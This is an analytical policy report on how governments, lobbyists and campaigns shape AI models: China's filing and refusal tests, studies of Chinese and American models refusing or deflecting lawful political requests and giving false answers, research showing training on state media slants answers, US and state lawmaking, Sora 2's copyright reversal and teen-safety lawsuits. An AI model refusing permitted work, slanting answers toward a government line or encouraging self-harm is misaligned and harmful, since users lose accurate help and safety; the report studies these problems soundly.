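The 90% mark is in the standard's main text. The bank sizes and the two refusal marks are in an appendix of reference methods, so they are formally less binding. However, the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions lists all three banks as required parts of a filing.

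The second bank must include at least 20 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The third must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. In a sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 from the second bank and may refuse no more than 15 from the third.

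A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about Chinese politics. The chatbot has to answer questions about the political system, and under the general test it should do so without harming the national image. The easiest way to do both is probably to give an answer close to the official line. Researchers who count only refusals will miss that kind of control.

Once the filing is complete, the service must display its model's name and filing number. The company still has to monitor what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter banned material, and assess the model again after major updates. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 services that completed filing in 2025. The total was 988 by 30 June 2026, according to AppInChina.

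Enforcement is harder to judge from outside. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models. But Pan and Xu cite reports of CAC audits that focused on political questions. They also quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

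### Refusals and slant in the models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

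Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology, and a user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect censorship.

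Those models date from 2023 and early 2025. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a better design to test ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. Its 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity came in sets of three that were identical except for the place: China, a foreign democracy or somewhere fictional. Because each model is compared with itself, its general caution can't explain a difference in its responses between places.

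The four main Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign country and 29% of those about the fictional one. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user in a Chinese city to official channels.

The models also refused 60% of requests that would help people act together, compared with 33% of those that only expressed a view. They even refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were stricter about criticism, though, and refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

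When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank by 42 percentage points. Much of the control instead took the form of deflection, such as recommending official channels or hedging so heavily that the response gave no real help. The models deflected 23% of the requests in Chinese, compared with 2% of those in English. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap again, though not to its size in English.

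Other studies give reasons not to treat Chinese models as a single group. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested nineteen models from various countries on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten models complied nearly as often as they did with other political claims, or more often. But political censorship partly explained the low scores of two Chinese developers, and in some cases the company's service blocked the answer before the model could refuse. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions asked in Russian about political figures at very high rates, but that some apparent refusals were statements that the model had no information about the person.

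The best evidence on slant comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies in *Nature*. The researchers found that 1.6% of the Chinese documents in a large public collection of training text matched state-coordinated media. The share reached 24% among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then trained Llama 2, an open American model, further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

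Commercial models showed the same tendency. Human judges who did not know which language an answer came from rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75% of comparisons. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the affected models. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but co-author Solomon Messing later found that newer models had memorised even more phrases from state media.

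### How much of this comes from the rules?

China's rules almost certainly cause some refusals. A developer that follows the standard must make its chatbot refuse nearly every question in a bank that covers subversion and separatism. The regulator has also named companies that tightened their filters during its campaign. Regulators tend to report success, but the changes this one described are specific and match its written demands.

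The size of the effect is much harder to determine, but Pan and Xu offer two clues. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a lack of skill or money can't fully explain the gap on more sensitive ones. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, also refused least. But it is only one model, with an academic background, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish cause.

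Training data is the main alternative explanation. A model trained on a censored internet will learn less about banned subjects and more about the official view, even if its developer never receives an instruction. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused 23% of requests about China and none of those about the foreign country. The CAC doesn't regulate these models, so Chinese rules aren't the only possible cause of this pattern. Developers may have trained the models to be careful about activities that could get a user arrested, or the models may have learned the pattern from their data.

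The other possible explanation is company caution, which is partly an effect of the rules. A company that expects a heavy penalty for one forbidden answer and little trouble for a needless refusal will block too much. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they asked the Chinese models to classify requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four did so without refusing, and 95% of the time they recognised that plain criticism was harmless as far as organising was concerned. The models could tell criticism from organising, but their safeguards often didn't reflect that distinction. General safety training could also produce this pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

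Researchers could get better evidence by testing one model before and after its compliance review, or by comparing a model's downloaded weights with the company's hosted service. The second method could at least separate what the developer trained into the model from the filters it added around it. The developers' own test records would help even more, but those go to the regulator.

Nobody has published a comparable before-and-after study of the American order. A drop in measured bias between two generations of GPT wouldn't show that the order had worked, because OpenAI also made many other changes between them and had its own commercial reasons to want a neutral product.

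### Comparing the two governments

China's rules are far more coercive than the American order. The CAC controls access to the whole domestic market and can fine companies or shut them down. An American developer that dislikes the order can give up federal sales and keep its other customers. A developer that breaks a contract gets time to correct the problem.

The American order also has a much narrower legal reach. It states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". At the signing, however, Trump urged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Verge predicted, in an article reposted as Boorghani's *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, that changes made for federal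 buyers would spread to public models because retraining is expensive. That is plausible, but a vendor can instead give an agency a separate system prompt and leave the public version unchanged.

China's rules apply to services offered to the public in China, but they can also affect users elsewhere. Anyone abroad who downloads an open Chinese model gets whatever restrictions its developer trained into the weights, though not the filters on the developer's own servers. Chinese state media reaches even American models through their training data, without any official having to contact the developer.

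Defenders of the American order say taxpayers shouldn't pay for a model that sacrifices accuracy to ideology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection for Americans against biased answers. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. A government that serves both parties has a legitimate interest in tools that both trust, even though perceived slant doesn't prove inaccuracy. That argument supports the truth-seeking principle more strongly than it supports a neutrality rule that singles out one side's ideas.

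The stated case for the Chinese standard is that generative AI has created many new risks and urgently needs a safety baseline. Much of the standard would be uncontroversial elsewhere, such as its requirements to get consent for using personal data, protect children and test for discrimination. It also limits needless refusals, which few other governments do. Companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft it, so it probably reflects some of their practical concerns. None of this justifies listing harm to the national image alongside terrorism, because a chatbot that obeys the rule will withhold accurate information that embarrasses the government.

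Both governments publish their general rules, but China's define passing more specifically. A Chinese developer knows the pass marks but has to guess which questions an official will ask. Under the proposed GSA clause, an American contractor would know neither the questions nor the pass mark until the government used a result against it. Ordinary users see even less. In China they can look up a chatbot's filing number but not its keyword list. Under the American memo, vendors send their disclosures to the purchasing agency, and no one is required to publish them.

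## Lobbying over the rules for releasing models

Lobbyists usually influence a model's release indirectly, by asking legislators or officials to change the rules on what developers must test, publish or postpone, rather than by asking a developer to change the model. For example, if lobbyists persuade a legislature to delete a clause requiring yearly audits, no outside auditor has to examine the developer's next model.

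Developers have to obey the rules, but they, their executives and their investors also fund many of the groups that lobby on those rules, so a campaign that looks like outside pressure on one developer may be funded by another. Lobbying is easier to trace than a phone call about a launch, because anyone with two drafts of a rule can compare them.

### The signing ceremony that Trump cancelled

President Trump planned to sign his executive order on AI and cybersecurity at a ceremony with technology executives on 21 May 2026. The White House cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump signed a revised order privately on 2 June.

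The administration had already dropped its strictest ideas by the time of the ceremony. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Officials had also considered compulsory early access to new models, and some wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, according to Mitchell's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026). The version that companies began hearing about on the evening of 19 May was voluntary.

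Nearly every account says that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had influence with him, raised objections with the president shortly before the ceremony. Officials had thought Sacks supported the order. It is much less clear whether anyone else helped to stop it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and the Washington Post reported that the three men's calls convinced him not to sign. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk replied that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Both had a reason to play down their role, but the reports that they helped to stop the order rely on unnamed sources.

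The cancellation may have had other causes. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation". Politico, as relayed in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, mentioned reports that the most prominent chief executives couldn't attend and were sending deputies. The evidence that Sacks's call caused the cancellation is moderate. Trump said publicly that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China, which closely resembled Sacks's argument. The evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg caused the cancellation is weak.

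Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow them down. He also feared that a voluntary system would one day become compulsory. Some companies wanted the government's access cut from 90 days to 14. One industry source asked why the Treasury should lead the search for software vulnerabilities when other agencies had more expertise. The source also asked whether a company could still let allied governments test a model during the 90 days.

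The industry was divided over the order, however. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, according to Fortune (2026). The activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

### What the lobbying changed in the order

A leaked copy of the May draft makes it possible to check what the delay achieved.

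| | Ideas discussed earlier in May | Leaked May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a model with the government | Compulsory, or a condition of contracts | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before other partners | Not reported | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Mandatory licensing | Hassett suggested approval like that for drugs | The order authorises none | The order authorises none, in the same words |
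| Who decides which models qualify | Not reported | The NSA's director | The NSA's director |

Apart from small wording changes, the only other difference is that the signed order adds the commerce secretary to the officials the framework's drafters must consult. Pompilio (2026) calls the two texts "nearly identical" in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, published by the legal site Lawfare. Press accounts of a cut from 90 days to 30 are also correct, and that cut is the main difference between the texts.

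The cut lets a developer give a model to its first partners up to 60 days sooner. That matters because a rival may launch a better model within weeks. But the developer could decline under either version, and the companies that wanted 14 days didn't get that.

The voluntary framework and the clause against licensing were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, so Sacks's call on the eve of the ceremony can't have put them there, though he may have helped to get them in earlier in May. A source told Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that Sacks secured the voluntary framework and the shorter window, and that he and another official had pushed for the language against licensing. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that after the signing he praised the order for expressly forbidding a licensing regime. Görgen writes that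 Sacks was still worried after officials had rewritten the draft to rule out mandatory licensing.

In an assessment published by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, Sean Cooksey, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, argued that Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the episode confirms that technology executives hold an "astonishing sway" over the executive branch, though it also finds the two texts largely similar. The two views are compatible, since a few people could stop a presidential signing at a few hours' notice, and what they gained was a twelve-day delay and a shorter window.

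The bigger change was the earlier move from compulsory to voluntary review. CSIS attributes it to pushback from the technology industry and other parts of the White House, so it is hard to say how much the industry contributed. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's comments internally, and Trump disliked regulation anyway.

The lobbying also failed to keep officials out of release decisions. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought the order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, had warned in May that abandoning the order would leave the government dealing with each company through back channels, with no stable rules. Within four weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline and the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and the 30-day limit applied in neither case.

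### The rival political funds

Two networks of political funds spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Each is built around super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The networks copied the crypto industry, whose fund Fairshake spent about $200 million in 2024. Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins.

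Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single national framework with light rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI search company Perplexity. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, favours stricter rules and has fought attempts to override state laws. But its co-founder Brad Carson told CNBC that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably replace those state laws (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026)).

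| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known donors | Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz, Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway, Perplexity | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

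Each network has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, plus a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Public First's non-profit, Public First Action, received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic says in *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action* (2026) that neither of its two donations can be used to influence an election. But a group with $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns, so the restriction doesn't fully separate Anthropic from the election spending. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC side, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

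Leading the Future won its first races in March, when it spent $500,000 to $750,000 each on Republicans in Texas and North Carolina. The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had led work on the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and he lost. Money alone doesn't explain the result, since the losing side spent nearly twice as much, though Leading the Future's supporters can call it their clearest victory.

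The victory also lost the fund some support. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, publicly distanced himself from it in October. By then both networks had mostly withdrawn from contested races. Sledge calculated from federal records that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general elections. In a late exception, the network spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

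The win counts in the table are a poor measure of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won without its support. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But Fairshake alone spent $166 million in this cycle, so those losses reflect crypto money at least as much as AI money.

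A better measure is what the winners do in office. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's. Both know the subject and want stricter rules. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

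Neither fund has yet secured a federal law that changes how developers release models. Leading the Future has the easier task because it mostly needs Congress not to act. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than AI money. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good.

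### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

Lobbying has had clearer effects in the states. California's legislature passed Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. The bills differ most in their requirements before a model's release.

| Duty on the developer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
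|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Yes | Kept |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Dropped |
| Be able to shut a model down fully | Yes | Dropped |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes, from 2026 | Dropped |
| Report serious safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Kept, usually within 15 days |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Kept |
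| Publish a report with each new frontier model | No | Added |

The new law, SB 53, mostly requires developers to explain a release, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped one. SB 53 also shifts the heaviest duties to the richest companies. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety plan, while SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train.

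Anthropic's influence is the best documented on either bill, and the evidence for it is strong. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators asking them to scrap a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. In August legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to act before harm. Wiener, the bill's author, acknowledged that the amendments responded to Anthropic among others. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amendments had no effect on any model because the bill was vetoed.

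OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead of the states. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill singled out large and expensive models even though a smaller one might be just as dangerous. That criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why SB 53 left out SB 1047's duty to withhold dangerous models, because SB 53 also uses size as a test.

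Newsom also asked three scholars to lead an expert report. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly criticised SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June, takes no position on any bill. It recommends that companies publish more about their models, that employees be protected when they report problems, and that the state collect reports of harmful incidents, an approach it calls "trust but verify". Wiener had introduced SB 53 with the employee protections, and in July he added requirements for companies to publish information about their models and report incidents. The report is therefore the most likely source of much of the final law.

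Bommasani and colleagues also wanted outsiders to check what companies claim, and recommended legal protection for third-party evaluators. SB 53 does much less to support outside checks. One version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025, shortly before the final vote. Technology companies had long opposed compulsory audits and seem the most likely to have pushed for this, but that is an inference from their interests and the timing.

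OpenAI had asked Newsom that August to treat developers as compliant if they had agreed to federal testing or signed the European code of practice. It got a small part of what it asked for, since the state may let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own rules on reporting incidents.

California's law has probably had a modest effect on releases, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already published safety plans and reports on their main models, but they can no longer quietly stop. The law also became a model for New York. CNBC reports that Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting duties and penalties in the RAISE Act, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supports the final version but still spent millions against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger one.

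### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show this by other means.

Independent experts chosen by the European Commission wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups took part, most by sending in comments on the drafts. The developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, where they could argue about details in person. The Commission had a practical reason to consult the developers, since the drafters needed to know which tests they could run. But two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe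 Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave the companies privileged access.

Early drafts of the code told developers to assess large-scale discrimination along with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The third draft, in March 2025, made discrimination a risk for developers to consider, and the final code leaves it out of the four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The evidence that lobbying caused this change is weak. Developers had asked for a shorter and simpler code, but the drafters also had a legal reason, because the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models can discriminate too.

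The developers didn't get everything they might have wanted, because the final code still calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. The exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. California dropped the comparable duty entirely.

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

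### Is safety advocacy a bid for favourable rules?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*). Regulatory capture means that a company bends rules to its own advantage, usually against smaller competitors. The argument is that a large developer can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams more easily than a start-up can, so frightening the public into demanding expensive rules would protect it from competition.

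Some of Anthropic's proposals coincide with its commercial interests. It supports tighter controls on chip exports and wants to stop competitors from training on its models' answers. Both measures would hold back Chinese developers. Critics of the Public First network make a similar complaint, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is a poor example of regulatory capture. The revenue threshold that 404 Media describes covers Anthropic but exempts the start-ups the rule was supposedly meant to crush. In 2024 Anthropic also asked California to make an earlier bill less strict, which a company seeking costly regulation to keep competitors out would be unlikely to do. Anthropic could still have been seeking rules that suited its existing practices, since a law that requires what it already does costs it very little.

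The charge of self-interest also applies to opponents of stricter rules. Barnett argues that AI company leaders are selected for believing in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it, so they are likely to lobby against restraint. Investors in Leading the Future have a financial interest in light rules. Dismissing proposals for self-interest alone would rule out almost every company's view on AI law.

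A better test of a rule is who would bear its cost and whether people with nothing to gain support it. Transparency rules do well on this test because the largest developers bear the cost and the scholars who advised California recommended them. Export controls on chips are harder to judge, since their cost falls mainly on foreign competitors and chipmakers, but there is also a serious security case for them.

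Anthropic's most demanding proposals would be expensive for Anthropic itself. In July 2026 it called for compulsory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block the deployment of models that could cause catastrophic harm. The US government had blocked Anthropic's own best model, which had come back online only three weeks earlier.

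## Campaigns that changed a product: Sora 2 and chatbots for teenagers

Interest groups can sometimes change an AI product without a new law. In October 2025, three days after launching its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI reversed one of the product's main rules when the owners of famous characters objected. Bereaved parents, child-safety groups and state attorneys general needed much longer to get OpenAI and Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, to add protections for teenagers. Character.AI isn't a frontier developer, but it is a useful comparison because some of the same lawyers sued both companies.

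### Sora 2's rules at launch

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing the short videos the model made. Users could put a copyrighted character in a video unless the owner had opted out, but they needed permission to show a recognisable public figure.

The difference matters most for owners who do nothing. Under an opt-out rule, a cartoonist who has never heard of Sora has in effect agreed to let it use her characters, whereas an opt-in rule would require her permission. Even the big studios had little time to respond. *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (Babu, 2025) reports that OpenAI began telling them and the talent agencies about the opt-out only about a week before the launch. Owners also could not withdraw a whole catalogue at once, but had to file a request for each character, according to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks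 Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025).

OpenAI let users record their own face and voice as a "cameo" and choose who could put them in a video. The company promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) to take measures to block all depictions of public figures except in cameos. The block did not cover dead people, and the family of Martin Luther King Jr. soon complained about videos of him.

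### The objections and the reversal

Users immediately made videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario, some of them offensive. On 3 October OpenAI's Sam Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that the characters' owners would get "more granular control" over their use, similar to the opt-in rule for likenesses, and could refuse it entirely. He also offered to share some revenue with owners who let users generate their characters.

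The best-known protests came after this announcement. On 6 October the film studios' association, the MPA (2025), complained that infringing videos had "proliferated" and said preventing them was OpenAI's responsibility. On 8 October the talent agency CAA accused OpenAI of exposing the agency's clients to significant risk, according to TheWrap's *CAA Takes Hard Line Against OpenAI’s Sora*. Another agency, UTA, called the product "exploitation", and WME had already opted all its clients out of Sora 2 (IQ Magazine's *Talent agencies hit out at OpenAI’s Sora 2*).

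Actors had a different complaint. OpenAI's rule already protected them, but its filters had failed to enforce it. During the invite-only launch, users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and he went to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the union, Cranston, OpenAI and the agencies published a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards (SAG-AFTRA (2025)).

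| | At launch | After the complaints | Announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | The owner decides, much as under an opt-in | 3 October |
| A user's own cameo | The user chose who could use it | The user could also restrict how others used it | 5 October |
| Historical figures | Allowed | Estates could ask OpenAI to block them | Mid-October |
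| Living performers | Permission required, but the filters missed some | The same rule, with stronger filters and a promise to handle complaints quickly | 20 October |

The last group to object was CODA, which represents Japanese anime, game and manga publishers. On 27 October it wrote to OpenAI asking it not to train on its members' work without permission, a request that none of these changes covered. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires consent beforehand, so a company can't escape liability by letting owners object later. Japanese officials warned that they might use a new AI law to investigate if OpenAI didn't cooperate, according to Hitmarker's *Japanese publishers demand OpenAI cease Sora 2 training on their creative works*.

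### What the rights holders won

Character owners got the default they wanted, but Altman warned that some forbidden videos would still get through, and Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* describes users quickly finding ways round the new controls. The MPA also wanted OpenAI to accept responsibility for infringement, which Altman's post did not do. CODA gained the least, because the new controls covered Sora's output and not its training data.

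The legal essay *Forgiveness Before Permission* criticises OpenAI because families still had to search the internet for misuse and then ask for its removal. In its defence, OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures (MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025)). That is a fair point about satire or a history lesson, but it doesn't explain why the company gave estates a way to object only after the King family complained.

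### Why OpenAI gave way

OpenAI had just told the studios that it would use an opt-out, and it dropped that plan within three days of launch, which is good evidence of outside influence. In his post, Altman credited feedback from users, rights holders and other groups. He later told reporters that the change came from talks with stakeholders and from reactions the company had not expected (Field, 2025, *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*).

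The surprise is hard to believe, since Altman's post says OpenAI spent "a lot of time discussing this before launch". The company may have planned to launch with loose rules, enjoy the publicity and tighten the rules once rights holders complained, but that plan would still have depended on their complaints. By the standard used for the earlier cases, the evidence that rights holders as a group changed the default is strong. It is much weaker for the MPA or CAA individually, because both made their public statements after the reversal, whatever they had said in private. Cranston and the union have a better claim to have brought about the stronger filters, because OpenAI signed a statement linking the filters to his case.

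The rights holders could also rely on existing law, since a studio that owns a character can sue for infringement. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* notes that Disney had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over Disney's cartoon characters, so OpenAI had reason to expect that studios would enforce their rights.

Disney later agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but neither happened. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was ending Sora, and the product closed on 26 April. A source told Axios that the Disney deal ended without any money changing hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026).

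There is little evidence that the rights holders caused Sora's closure. OpenAI said it needed the computing power and wanted the team to focus on robotics research (Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). Downloads had also fallen 45% by January. Stricter rules on characters may have made the app less fun, but its novelty may also have worn off. Civil-society groups complained that the closure did nothing for people harmed by earlier videos (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*).

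### The campaign over teenagers

The campaign over teenagers began in 2024, when the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had killed himself, sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had encouraged him. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and argued that he had broken its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm.

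Specialist groups run many of these cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), which describes itself as a litigation and advocacy organisation, helped file the first suits against Character.AI. On 16 October 2026 it brought three more suits, against OpenAI. It expects the new suits to join a San Francisco proceeding that groups similar claims about ChatGPT.

State attorneys general added official pressure. Several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 lawsuit. In 2025 coalitions of attorneys general told the major AI companies to stop sexual conversations with children, and later to deal with flattering and delusional answers (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The requests were informal, but the officials making them can sue. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman.

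### What the companies changed

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and added restrictions. After the Raine lawsuit, it stopped the chatbot from discussing suicide with users under 18. Thubron reports that OpenAI relaxed some mental-health restrictions a month later. By 30 September 2025 it had introduced parental controls, which also let parents switch off a teenager's private messages in Sora.

Character.AI went much further. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day, a limit it planned to lower gradually (Fortune (2025)). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. To identify minors, the company combined its own age-estimation model with outside services such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

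The ban affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the ban but doubted the age checks. Stricter checks catch more teenagers but also make more adults prove their age to an outside company, which is the same trade-off as with Fable 5's filters.

### Do the protections work?

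There is little public evidence that the new protections have reduced harm, and the most serious evidence against them is an allegation. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, say ChatGPT knew his age. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that he asked it about ending his life 23 days before his death and that it alerted nobody. If that is true, the failure came after OpenAI made its changes, and a better age estimate would not have prevented it. No court has tested the claim, and one case can't show how often the safeguards fail or have helped.

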